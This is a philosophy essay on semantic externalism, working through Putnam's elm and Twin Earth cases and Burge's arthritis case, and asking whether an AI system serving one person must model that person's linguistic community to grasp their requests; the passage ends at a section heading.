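# Semantic externalism and whether a person's intentions depend on the usage of their linguistic community

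## The question and the ideas it rests on

Semantic externalism is the view that what a person means or thinks depends partly on things outside that person's body. It took its modern form in the philosophy of language and mind in the 1970s. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for it about the meanings of words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Tyler Burge extended it to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental* (1979), arguing that some of what a person believes, wants or intends depends on how other people use words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* traces an older version to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, that a person can mean something by a sign only where there is a custom of using it.

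Suppose Nora is planning a stew and asks her brother Tom to buy a bag of shallots. She has cooked with shallots before and knows that they are small, taste milder than onions, and go well in stews. But she wrongly thinks that any small onion is a shallot, including the round white pearl onions that shops sell for pickling. The shop has run out of shallots, so Tom, who knows what she counts as a shallot, comes home with pearl onions. Has he bought what she asked for?

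There is a case that Tom brought what Nora asked for, since pearl onions fit what she had in mind, and she will be perfectly happy with them if she never finds out that they aren't shallots. But if a greengrocer told her, she probably wouldn't reply that they were shallots in her sense of the word. She would say that she'd had it wrong, and she might add that Tom hadn't brought what she asked for. What she requested could depend on her own idea of a shallot, or on her linguistic community, meaning the speakers whose usage she shares and whose corrections she accepts.

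### Content, extension and satisfaction

The content of a thought is what the person is thinking about and what they think about it. We usually report it with a phrase beginning with "that" or "to", as in "Nora believes *that shallots go well in stews*" and "Nora intends *to cook with shallots tomorrow*".

The extension of a word is the set of things to which it applies. In Putnam's example, the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Putnam warned that this is a severe idealization, since a word like "tree" has many borderline cases. There is also more to meaning than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but differ in meaning, and someone could believe that worms have hearts while doubting that they have kidneys. So two contents can differ even when their extensions match.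 Nora's case is simpler, because the extensions differ and therefore the contents do too.

A satisfaction condition is what would have to happen for a request or an intention to be fulfilled. Tom fulfils Nora's request if he buys a bag of things in the extension of "shallot". The pearl onions fulfil it if Nora's usage determines that extension, but not if greengrocers' usage does.

Her way of drawing it belongs to her idiolect, her own version of English. Everyone has an idiolect, and it commonly includes words the speaker only half understands. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson said that until recently he had thought arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits. He did not know that gout counted as arthritis. When a doctor told him (wrongly, as it turned out) that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. If his own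 beliefs determine the extension of "arthritis" in his idiolect, that extension excluded gout, even though doctors used the word to include it.

Many people feel that a person's own attitudes and behavior must ultimately determine what she means. Interpreting people by the usage of others seems to conflict with this. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* argues that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a speaker's beliefs about a word go far beyond the few sentences she would list if asked. Nora's readiness to defer to the greengrocer, for example, is one of her own attitudes.

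Beliefs, desires and intentions all have content, but they relate to the world in different ways. If Nora believes that there are shallots in the cupboard and there are none, she should change the belief. If she wants shallots to be there and there are none, her desire is not mistaken, and satisfying it requires changing what is in the cupboard. An intention is like a desire in this respect, but it also involves a decision. As Malle and Knobe (2001) point out in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, a person can want to scream at her boss but have firmly decided not to.

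Intentions also differ from desires in a way that matters for requests, because people can want almost anything, including things that only someone else can do, but they intend only their own actions. Malle and Knobe looked for this pattern in newspaper and magazine English. The content referred to the person with the intention or desire in 98% of cases after "intend", "plan" and "decide", but in 63% after "want", "wish" and "hope". They also gave 109 college students sentences with the verb missing. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!", 94% chose a verb of desire. When the sentence was about the speaker's own return, 82% chose a verb of intention. This is evidence about how people apply the words, and Malle and Knobe put aside the question of what intentions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that some philosophers take "I intend that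 such-and-such happen" to be the basic form.

On the ordinary usage, then, Nora doesn't strictly intend Tom's purchase. She wants him to buy shallots, and she intends to get him to do it by asking and to cook with what he brings. *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* recounts that the philosopher John Searle drew the same distinction in terms of satisfaction. On his account, a state of affairs can satisfy a desire, but it takes an action to satisfy an intention. If a neighbor happens to leave shallots on the doorstep, Nora's desire to have some is satisfied, but her intention to get Tom to buy some is not. People often use "what Nora intends" to cover both her desires and her intentions. All of them involve shallots, so the question of who settles what counts as a shallot applies to each.

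### Two people who are identical on the inside

The usual way to find out whether content depends on something outside the person is to imagine two people who are alike on the inside, molecule for molecule, and ask whether their thoughts could still differ. Internalism, which Burge calls individualism, is the view that they could not, and externalism is the view that they could.

Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, gives the standard wording of internalism, which is that thought contents always "supervene" on properties intrinsic to the thinker. This means that any two possible people who share all their intrinsic properties also have thoughts with the same contents. Externalism is the claim that at least one possible pair share all their intrinsic properties but differ in the contents of their thoughts. An externalist can therefore grant that the contents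 of many thoughts depend on nothing outside the thinker.

Philosophers call content narrow if any two people who are internally identical must share it, and wide if it depends partly on the person's surroundings. The terms go back to Putnam's distinction between narrow and wide psychological states. Being jealous of someone is a wide state, because the other person has to exist.

Now suppose Nora has a duplicate, Nora-2, who has the same brain and kitchen habits and says the same words, but lives among people who use "shallot" for every small onion, including pearl onions. Nobody has corrected either woman. When Nora-2 asks for shallots, pearl onions satisfy her request. If Nora has asked for something else, then what she asked for depends on something outside her, because the two women differ only in how the people around them talk. Burge described a case of this kind in which a medical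 patient's bodily history and sensations stay the same and only the social environment changes. An internalist can reply that both women asked for the same thing, small onions, and that Nora just used the wrong word for it.

The externalist claims that the content of Nora's request would have been different, which is a stronger claim than that her request would have led Tom to a different crate. An example from Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982) shows the difference. A man called Alfred believes of a particular apple that it is wholesome. If the apple were swapped for one that looks the same but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief would be false, though nothing in Alfred would have changed. Burge doesn't count this as support for externalism, because Alfred believes the same thing in both situations, only of a different apple.

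Other people's usage is only one part of a person's environment. A thought experiment can instead hold usage fixed and change the physical world, as Putnam did when he imagined a planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. *Other Bodies* compares this method with changing usage, and the two support different views. Changing usage supports social externalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the position that the contents of attitudes, which include intentions, depend essentially on the norms of our social environments. In practice, social and physical dependence mix. Burge thinks the difference between thoughts on the two planets comes mainly from the liquids, but by way of what other people there think and mean.

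Someone can still accept one without the other, as Davidson did. He agreed with Putnam that what our words mean depends partly on the circumstances in which we learned and used them. But he rejected Burge's claim that we must give a person's words the meaning they have in the community. He accepted only a weaker social requirement, that a speaker who wants to be understood has to give the audience the clues they need. Only social externalism makes what Nora asked for depend partly on how greengrocers use the word, so someone can be an externalist and still hold that she asked for small onions.

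Davidson argued that a thought can depend on things outside the head without being outside the head itself, and he compared it with a sunburn. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun. If two people have skin in exactly the same condition, one from an afternoon on the beach and the other from a lamp, only the first is sunburned. The sunburn is on the skin, even though whether it counts as a sunburn depends on the sun. In the same way, Nora's intention can be a state of Nora, and even of her brain, although it is an intention *about shallots* partly because of how people talk at the market.

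The comparison also helps clarify the word "depends". No internalist denies that other people influenced Nora's thoughts, since she learned the word "shallot" from them. In a 2014 interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez's *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge described a stronger relation that he calls constitutive dependence, in which a mental state depends on relations to its surroundings for being the kind of state that it is. Similarly, skin damage caused by the lamp would not be a sunburn, even if the damage itself were exactly the same.

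"Inside" is the harder word to define. If it means the physical processes within the skin, then René Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, counts as an externalist, because he thought that the contents of the mind did not depend on anything physical. If it means whatever is within the skin, physical or otherwise, a case from the philosopher Katalin Farkas raises a problem. Of two otherwise identical people in 1750, one has meningitis and the other has a similar-looking disease that involves a different bacterium. The case is like Putnam's story about water, except that the difference is inside the patients' heads. Gertler concludes that "externalism" does not name a single thesis. That may well be right, but Nora's case does not require an exact border between inside and outside. We can hold her fixed in every respect that anyone might count as internal, vary only how other people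 use "shallot", and ask whether her request changes.

Philosophers still disagree on the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that many philosophers rejected Burge's view at first, but few denied it by the early 21st century. A 2009 survey that Gertler cites found a much closer split, with a bare majority calling themselves externalists. The survey is probably the better guide, and even some of those externalists may agree with Davidson about usage.

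### The community argument

The question arises for AI because some people think it is easier to build a system that tries to do what one person wants than to build one that has human values. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment in the first way. If one person's intentions depend on how a whole community uses words, the easier task may include part of the harder one.

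That worry can be stated as an argument, here called the community argument. It is a reconstruction from published parts, and no author seems to have stated it in full. It concerns an AI system and its principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts.

1. The usage of a person's linguistic community partly fixes the content of what that person intends.
2. To model an intention is to represent its content correctly.
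3. To represent a content correctly, a system must represent what fixes it.
4. So a system that models even one principal's intentions must include a model of the principal's linguistic community.

The first premise is social externalism, applied to intentions. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes a similar claim, that if Putnam and Burge were right, many of the facts that bear on meaning are social. The second premise sets the standard for success. Suppose an AI system takes Nora's order and records that she wants small onions of any kind. This is true to her beliefs, but if greengrocers' usage helps determine what she asked for, the system has got her request wrong. The third premise moves from what determines a content to what a system must represent. To get Nora's order right, the system would need to represent how cooks and greengrocers use "shallot" as well as what Nora believes about shallots.

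Some may want to go one step further:

5. A model of a linguistic community amounts to a model of the values that its members share.

This addition rests on the idea that a community's words reflect its judgments, so that somebody who has learned what people call "rude", "fair" or "safe" has learned a good deal about what they care about. The addition is needed to conclude that a system could not serve even one person without modeling shared human values, because the argument otherwise supports only a conclusion about how people use words.

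LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, defends the claim that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. This is the closest published argument to the community argument, but it goes in the opposite direction. LaCroix argues from values to language, whereas the community argument starts with one person's request and reasons through language to everybody's values.

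## Elm and beech: Putnam on leaving a word's application to experts

The community argument starts from the claim that other people's usage partly fixes what a person intends. The best-known argument for a claim of this kind comes from Putnam's 1975 essay, although it is about words, not intentions. Putnam was attacking a view of meaning that he thought most earlier philosophers had shared, and he reduced it to two assumptions. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. Putnam counted memories and dispositions as psychological states, so a person can know what "rabbit" means without currently thinking about rabbits. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, so words with the same meaning must apply to the same things.

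Both assumptions sound harmless, but together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what the speaker's words apply to. Suppose two speakers are in the same psychological state, in the narrow sense that leaves out their surroundings. If knowing a meaning is a state of that kind, they attach the same meaning to a given word, and if meaning determines extension, the word applies to the same things for both of them. So a single pair of speakers who match psychologically, but whose word applies to different things, would show that no notion of meaning satisfies both assumptions. This is true even if meanings are abstract objects rather than things in the mind, as the logicians Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap held, because a speaker still has to grasp the object, and grasping it is a psychological act.

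### Trees and saucepans

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had exactly the same concept of both, something like "common deciduous tree". Yet when he used the words, "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches, as they do for everyone else. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong.

That shows that Putnam's concept didn't fix the extension, but not quite that his whole psychological state didn't. "Elm" and "beech" are different words, and he granted that knowing what one word means is a different state from knowing what another means. He answered this with Twin Earth, his imaginary planet almost exactly like ours, by supposing that people there use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. His duplicate on Twin Earth is identical to him molecule for molecule, thinks the same sentences, and knows just as little about trees,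 but is talking about beeches when he says "elm". Putnam thought it absurd to suppose that their psychological states differed at all, and he concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

He gave a similar example with metals. Suppose that only an expert can tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, that molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminum is here, and that the two names are switched there. Then the "aluminum" pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum. (Putnam admitted that he used the word "molybdenum" without knowing whether anyone can make a pan out of it.) An ordinary cook here and an ordinary cook there may be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminum", but they are talking about different metals. A metallurgist from either planet could easily tell the metals apart, so only some members of each linguistic community would confuse them.

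### Gold and the division of linguistic labor

Putnam argued that a word can have a definite extension even for someone who couldn't pick out a single thing in it, because speakers divide up the work. He called this the division of linguistic labor. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold wedding rings, others sell them, and others can tell whether a ring is really gold. Most wearers want real gold, but neither they nor most sellers need to be able to test for it, as long as fraud is rare and there is an expert to consult. Everyone to whom gold matters has to acquire the word "gold", but only a few have to learn to recognize the metal, so the community as a whole has the criteria even though most of its members don't.

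Leaving a word's application to experts depends on an ordinary division of labor. People who can't test for gold learn the word "gold" because they still have a use for it. Putnam thought philosophers had pictured words too much as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone, when some are more like steamships, which need a crew.

Putnam hypothesized that every linguistic community has at least some words of this kind. Only some of the speakers who acquire such a word know the criteria for applying it, and everyone else's use depends on structured cooperation with them. He suggested that sociolinguists investigate this, and wondered whether societies with very little specialization might be exceptions. If they weren't, one might guess that dividing linguistic labor is a basic trait of our species. The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because a few such words in each community would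 make it true.

Putnam's division of linguistic labor doesn't apply to every word. His own example of an exception was "chair", since people can recognize a chair without consulting a specialist. He thought that more and more words had come to exhibit the division as science developed, "water" among them. Probably every adult now knows that water is H2O, but few could distinguish it from a liquid that superficially resembled it. The experts needn't be scientists. Moldovan (2016), in *Deference and Stereotypes*, cites Keith Donnellan's example of "carburetor", for which the expert is a mechanic. A request for a carburetor may therefore depend on a mechanic's knowledge, but a request for a chair doesn't depend on anyone's expertise. So Putnam's argument can support the community argument for only some requests, unless ordinary speakers' usage can play the same role as expert usage.

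A speaker can't leave everything to the experts. Putnam thought there wouldn't be much point in discussing tigers with a man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. To count as having acquired a word, a speaker has to know its stereotype, the conventional idea of what such things are like, which may be inaccurate. English speakers have to know that tigers have stripes, but they don't have to know the shape of an elm leaf. These requirements could easily have been different, and Putnam imagined a tribe in which anyone who can't recognize an elm is said not to know the word. Moldovan concludes that a speaker can intend to defer and fail. A beginner in English who parrots "I have seen tigers in the street today" without knowing what any of the words mean hasn't said anything about tigers, however sincerely he intends to use the words in the standard way.

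### Water before chemistry

Putnam's most famous example, the version of Twin Earth whose rivers contain a lookalike of water called XYZ, works differently because it is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and his exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth. Putnam concluded that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his duplicate's applied to XYZ, even though scientists on both planets would have needed about fifty years to find this out.

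Nobody in 1750 could have corrected Oscar, so the difference can't come from experts. Putnam attributed it to the liquids. When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", they intend the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as what they and other speakers have been calling water. Establishing whether a new sample is the same liquid may take a great deal of research, but on Putnam's view there is already a fact about it. He mentioned that one could treat the story as a division of labor across time, presumably with later chemists as the experts, but he didn't develop the idea. Without that idea, the water example shows a dependence on the physical world, and only the tree and pan examples show a dependence on other speakers.

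The verdict about 1750 is also easier to doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at the local liquid would not have singled out H2O before modern chemistry, and that Putnam simply stipulated that "water" meant then what it means now. Mellor (1977), in *Natural kinds*, argued more broadly that Putnam's account of extension is false of nearly all natural kinds, the kinds into which nature supposedly sorts things, such as gold or elms. One of his complaints was that people choose specimens to fit the botany and genetics they already have, so the specimens can't be what first gave the word its extension.

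Putnam had a reply of sorts in the original essay. Suppose no test known to Archimedes could distinguish a certain piece of metal from gold, but a modern laboratory could. Putnam held that Archimedes would have called it gold and would have been wrong. He imagined Archimedes watching experiments in which the metal perhaps separated into two when it melted, or vaporized at the wrong temperature. Archimedes could see that it behaved unlike everything else he called gold, and Putnam had no doubt that he would have agreed it wasn't gold once someone explained that its structure was different. But Putnam admitted that we can't be certain ancient Greek words worked like ours. Later externalists have put less weight on any original act of pointing, which allows them to say that a word's meaning can shift as science develops.

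Putnam later defended his verdict by appealing to people's intentions. According to Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism*, he claimed that people had long intended to count a liquid as water only if it had the same composition as the standard examples, even before they knew what that composition was. McDowell thinks that Putnam's other views undercut this claim. Putnam had come to hold that composition is important because it explains how a substance behaves. But if a liquid with a completely different composition behaved just like water, modern chemistry would be badly wrong somewhere, and chemists would have lost their reason for sorting liquids by composition. McDowell therefore prefers to leave open whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water. This objection may be slightly unfair to the original story, in which the liquids have to be alike only at normal temperatures and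 pressures and could still behave differently in a laboratory.

Some historical evidence also counts against the standing intention. McDowell cites the historian G.E.R. Lloyd on experiments that Aristotle reported. Aristotle called the liquid that condensed from heated wine "water", just like the liquid from seawater, although the wine condensate would have contained some alcohol. He classed water as an element, and according to *Water and the Development of the Concept of Chemical Substance*, his view considerably influenced Arabic and European thinkers throughout the Middle Ages. It is hard to be confident that a typical speaker in 1750 had any settled intention about the composition of water.

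None of this weakens the elm example much, because there are botanists now, and a speaker who can't recognize elms can rely on them. Mellor's complaint may even make the extension of "elm" look more socially determined. If botanists choose their specimens to fit what they already know, then the botanists do more than the specimens to determine what the word applies to.

### From words to attitudes

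Putnam held that he and his duplicate mean different things by "elm" even though their psychological states are the same. He also supposed that Oscar and his duplicate had the same thoughts and feelings. So someone could accept the whole essay and still hold that intentions are entirely internal. On that view, the meaning of the words a person uses to state an intention would depend on other people, but the intention itself wouldn't.

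According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge and the British philosopher Colin McGinn soon pointed out that the argument also applies to attitudes, because we use the same words to report what people think. If Oscar's duplicate has never encountered or heard of water, it seems wrong to report him as believing that *water* quenches thirst, even if he would use that sentence himself. Burge concluded that the two men are in no sense duplicates in their thoughts. By the same reasoning, if Putnam intends to plant an elm, his duplicate on the planet with the switched names intends to plant a beech.

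Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, notes that Putnam's conclusion still holds after this correction. The duplicates no longer share all their beliefs, but they share every internal physical property, and their words still apply to different things. Extending the conclusion from words to attitudes relies on taking ordinary reports of what people think fairly literally, which an internalist may refuse to do.

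### Asking a gardener for an elm

Suppose Martin asks a gardener, Ines, to plant an elm by his gate. Like Putnam, he can't tell an elm from a beech. If Ines plants a beech, he will be delighted with it and may never find out that it isn't an elm.

An internalist might say that Nora's small onions were what she had in mind, since she had her own idea of what a shallot was. It is harder to say that Ines has given Martin what he had in mind, because he thinks of an elm only as a common deciduous tree. If that idea fixed what he asked for, an oak would do. Now suppose that he asks for an elm by the gate and a beech by the pond. To fulfil the request, Ines has to plant them in those places, and which tree counts as which depends on how people who know trees use the words. Martin's own concepts don't distinguish the two, so if they fixed the request, she could also fulfil it by planting two elms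 or by swapping the trees. If we moved Martin, with nothing inside him changed, to the planet where the names are switched, the same sentence would be a request for the trees the other way round.

Ines has to know enough about trees to get an elm. She can check the leaves and bark, or she can buy from a nursery that labels its trees correctly, in which case she relies on someone else much as Martin relies on her. Someone in this chain has to be able to recognize an elm.

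Ines needs to know little about botanists to get the order right. She may never have read any botany, as long as she sorts the trees in front of her as botanists would. She has to ask whose classification Martin would accept only if the nursery offers her a specimen that growers and botanists classify differently. This is a problem for the community argument, which depends on the premise that representing a content correctly means representing whatever fixes it. Ines represents the content of Martin's request by thinking of elms. Botanists help to make it a request for an elm, but she doesn't have to think about them, and it isn't obvious why an AI system that placed the order would have to either. A defender of the premise could reply that her grasp of the word "elm" is already a model of how other people use it, but if so, the model can be very small.

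Mainly, she needs to know that Martin is using the ordinary English word and would accept correction about it. If he says he wants an elm like the one outside his grandmother's house, and that tree was a beech, a botanist can't tell her which he would rather have, so she should ask him. It also helps to know what the tree is for. If he only wants shade, she might suggest that a beech would be just as good, which would give him a reason to change the order but wouldn't make a beech an elm.

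### Whether experts fix the meaning or only recognize the tree

Briscoe accepts that laypeople depend on experts but denies that this shows anything about what their words mean. He thinks Putnam conflated two senses of "fixing" an extension. A chemist can fix the extension of "gold" in the first sense by finding out which things are gold. Whatever makes the word apply to those things and not to others fixes its extension in the second sense. Laypeople can't do the chemist's job, but their own understanding may still determine what their words apply to.

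A customer points to a ring that really is gold. By "gold" she means any metal with the same underlying structure as this ring, whatever that structure is. She couldn't describe the structure, and a lump of pyrite might fool her, but her own rule still divides all metal into gold and everything else. When she takes another ring to a jeweler, the jeweler tells her whether it is gold but doesn't determine what counts as gold in her sense of the word. Briscoe thinks that only the ability to recognize gold reliably is social. He isn't an internalist, since he accepts that the ring's actual structure matters, but he thinks the division of labor gives no reason to let other speakers' usage determine what a word means in the customer's idiolect.

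Some of Putnam's own claims support him. If structure settled what "gold" applied to in Archimedes' day, before anyone knew the structure, experts seem to have nothing left to settle. Briscoe points out that in a later book Putnam denied that expert knowledge accounts for the reference of "water". Brzozowski (2013), in *How to Frege–Dummett a Putnam*, finds a similar tension. On one reading of Putnam's account, we have to give up either the division of linguistic labor or a strong version of the claim that a word like "gold" refers to the same kind of thing in every possible situation. Brzozowski thinks an example from the naming of species favors keeping the division of labor.

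Donnellan, as Moldovan explains him, distinguishes relying on an expert for the truth of a claim from relying on a community for the meaning of a word. This partly answers Briscoe. Suppose Martin tells a friend that he has an elm by the gate, because Ines told him so. If Ines planted a beech by mistake, what he says is false. But it is false only because "elm", as he uses it, already applies to elms, and he didn't get that from what Ines told him about this tree. So people may well consult experts about what is true and also depend on them for what they mean. The distinction doesn't prove that they do, however, and Briscoe would say that Martin's own understanding supplies the meaning.

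It is hard to see how it could for elms. The customer's rule about gold needs a sample, and Martin has no tree that he could point to as an elm. Briscoe, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, replies that gold and its imitations look alike to most people, but elms and beeches differ visibly in their leaves, bark and wood, so someone who can't tell them apart doesn't know, or only partly knows, what the English words mean. Putnam's confession would then show only that people can pass on words they half understand, as when a driver repeats what the mechanic said about a gasket. That may be a fair description of Martin, but Ines can still get his order right or wrong, and something has to determine which.

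Even when a speaker has a sample, its structure doesn't always settle what else the word applies to. Briscoe himself mentions that experts treat rubies and sapphires as distinct varieties, although both are aluminum oxide. If a customer's rule for "ruby" were "whatever has the same structure as this stone", a sapphire would count as a ruby. She could add color to her rule, but if she had learned "topaz" when it covered only yellow stones and used the same kind of rule, she would leave out the blue, brown and pink stones that experts now call topaz. If she wants a ruby or a topaz as the trade understands them, she has to follow the experts' classification.

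Briscoe's best option is the philosopher John Searle's suggestion that someone like Martin understands "elm" as the kind of tree that the experts he relies on call "elm". That would make the meaning part of Martin's own understanding again, though it would also make his thought partly about a word. But the description picks out elms only because those experts use "elm" for elms, and if they had used it for beeches, Martin would have ordered a beech.

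## Arthritis in the thigh: Burge on thoughts that depend on other people's usage

Putnam's examples were about words, mostly words for subjects that have experts. In his 1979 paper, Burge extended the argument to thoughts and did not require that there be experts. His main example is a man who visits his doctor.

The man is rational, speaks English well, and has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that cancer of the liver would be worse. He also thinks it has now spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor he is afraid of this. The doctor answers that it can't have spread there, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints. Burge remarks that the man could have found this in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up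 the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge did not name the patient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him Bert, and uses the name Ernie for the man he would have been in a different community. Having two names is convenient, but Burge was describing a single man and another way his life might have gone.

### The same man in another community

The story so far is the first of three steps. Before the doctor corrects him, Bert falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Describing him this way involves a judgment that is easy to make without noticing, namely that his belief is about arthritis.

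Burge then imagines a community in which doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the man's thigh. Perhaps nobody there ever singled out arthritis as a family of diseases, or perhaps it has another name that few laypeople use. Ernie grows up in this community, so his use of the word is correct, though the same use is a mistake where Bert lives.

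Everything about the man himself stays the same from birth until he tells the doctor of his fear. Bert and Ernie have the same diseases, pains and mental images, make the same movements and receive the same sensory stimulation. The same words run through their heads, and they hear and say the same words at the same times. Each picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading and never came across anything for or against applying it to a thigh. The same physical causes would lead each to agree with the sentence "I have arthritis in the thigh". Burge's description leaves out what the man's thoughts are about, since including that would assume an answer to whether the two men think the same things. Their lives diverge only when the doctor replies, and Burge notes that he could have had the man die just before that.

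In the third step, Burge judges that Ernie lacks some, and probably all, of the thoughts about arthritis that Bert has. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis in Ernie's community, Burge supposes that Ernie has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. We can't report Ernie's beliefs with our word "arthritis" either, because it applies to fewer ailments than his does. So when each man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", Bert expresses a false belief about arthritis, while Ernie expresses a true belief about something else.

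Burge thinks that what the man believes has changed here, not just whether it is true. A change from false to true wouldn't be enough by itself, as the case of Alfred's apple showed. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that Burge didn't offer this as a deductive proof. Someone can describe Ernie differently without contradicting anything in the story, so the conclusion depends on the judgment that Burge's description is the most natural one.

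### Bert intends to have his arthritis treated

Suppose that Bert goes to the clinic intending to have his arthritis treated. If Burge is right, treatment for his wrists, fingers and ankles fulfils this intention, even if nobody treats his thigh. Ernie would express his intention in the same words, but his intention also covers the ailment in his thigh, so a treatment that worked only on joints would fulfil it only in part.

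The difference is sharper if the intention is to have *the arthritis in his thigh* treated. The right drug can fulfil Ernie's intention, but nothing the doctor does can fulfil Bert's, because arthritis doesn't occur in thighs. Bert will be pleased if the doctor cures his pain, but he will have recovered from something other than arthritis.

Bert also intends to find out what is wrong with his leg and to get rid of the pain, as he shows when he asks what else the trouble might be. The second intention is fulfilled once his leg stops hurting. Both intentions are about a pain and a leg, so differences in how people use "arthritis" don't affect them. Bert and Ernie share them, and a good doctor will pay more attention to them than to the word. All of this is acceptable to an externalist, who claims only that usage helps determine some of Bert's intentions.

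The intention is an addition to Burge's story, in which the patient has beliefs and a fear. But Burge meant the result to be general. In a passage that Sawyer quotes, he says the case requires a person "believing (or having some attitude characterized by) a content" that the person incompletely understands. In *Other Bodies* he summarizes the 1979 result as showing that the contents of a person's "propositional attitudes" vary with the community's use of words. Propositional attitudes are beliefs, hopes, intentions and other states that have a content, and his example there is a hope that there is some water within twenty miles. The argument requires only that we report the attitude with a word that the person half understands, so it applies to intentions as well as to beliefs and hopes.

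### Half-understood words and literal reports

Burge said that "the key to the thought experiment" is that we can attribute a notion to someone who incompletely understands it. An ordinary factual mistake doesn't seem to be enough for the experiment to work. Suppose Bert thinks he has arthritis in his left knee, but the knee is actually sprained. He is wrong about his knee but not about what arthritis is, and Ernie would be wrong about his knee too.

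The line between mistakes about a concept and mistakes about the world isn't sharp, and Burge doubted that any mistake was ever purely about a concept. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, quote him as saying that notions such as incomplete understanding and conceptual error should carry "little theoretical weight". He later described a man who understands the word "sofa" perfectly well but has a strange theory about sofas, so social externalism in general doesn't depend on misunderstanding, even though the arthritis case does.

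The case also depends on taking what people say about each other's thoughts at face value. Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with Hank, who doesn't know that his dull next-door neighbor is the most wanted criminal in America. We can truly say that Hank believes that his neighbor is unremarkable, but it would be misleading at best to say he believes that the most wanted man in America is unremarkable, even though this is the same man. A phrase occurs obliquely when we can't freely swap it for another that refers to the same thing. Burge treated such phrases as a primary means of identifying what a person thinks. "Arthritis" occurs obliquely in "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh", so if that report is true as it stands, arthritis is part of what Bert believes.

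Burge starts from the claim that if it is correct to report someone as believing something, they believe it. Stubbs calls this practically a tautology, but it is one only if "correct" means strictly true. People accept many loose reports because they are good enough for the purpose, and an internalist can say that the report of Bert's belief about arthritis is one of them. Burge thinks that we ordinarily take such reports literally even when we know that the speaker's understanding is incomplete, and that anyone who disagrees needs to give a reason. Not taking them literally also leads to what Sawyer describes as a loss of generality. We can say that people who believe they have arthritis often avoid heavy lifting, and this covers Bert, his doctor and thousands of others. If everybody with a slightly different idea of arthritis has a different belief, it is much harder to say what they have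 in common.

Philosophers disagree about whether Burge's argument also requires Bert to be willing to accept correction. Burge wrote that people who use a language have "assumed responsibility for communal conventions". Buckley, in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, takes him to hold that a competent speaker defers to the linguistic community whether or not there are experts on a particular term. Cappelen and Deutsch find no mention of deference in the 1979 paper, and they think the argument works without it, since Burge changes only the word's meaning in the community and keeps the man the same. They compare this with proper names, using an example in which no one is an expert on the person named. Max knows nothing about a man called Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had received that name and taken that job, the name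 could have reached Max in exactly the same way, and Max would have been thinking about the twin.

They also describe a rebel who believes that experts are part of a repressive social machine and refuses to defer to them on anything. It is natural to say that this person can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. It is also not obvious who the experts would be. A world authority on arthritis might speak only Mandarin, or might speak English but wrongly think that "arthritis" covers muscles too. If she is an expert on the English word only because she uses it correctly, her opinion can't be what makes her use correct.

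They may be right that Bert's thoughts would be about arthritis even if he refused to accept correction. But his reaction to the doctor is our best evidence of what he had in mind. If he had replied that he would go on calling the thing in his thigh arthritis no matter what doctors called it, we might suspect he had been talking about something else all along. So Bert's willingness to accept correction makes Burge's judgment about him more convincing, whether or not it helps make the judgment true.

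### Beyond diseases

Burge said the argument didn't depend on what kind of word "arthritis" is. He could have used a word for an artifact, a color, a social role, a historical style or a bodily movement, or an abstract noun. The paper's other examples involve "sofa", "brisket" and "contract".

This goes much further than Putnam, who thought that nobody needs an expert to recognize a chair. Burge's argument requires no experts, only a word that most people use in one way and somebody misunderstands. If a customer who thinks brisket is any cheap cut of beef orders two kilos of it, the butcher should bring brisket, and ordinary cooks know what that is. Since people can misunderstand almost any word, almost any request could depend on the community's usage. The community argument's first premise, that usage partly fixes what a person intends, therefore covers far more cases than it would on Putnam's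 argument alone. But Burge's examples show this only for people who misunderstand something or have not quite grasped it.

### Four ways to redescribe Bert

Burge considered four descriptions of Bert that would avoid his conclusion.

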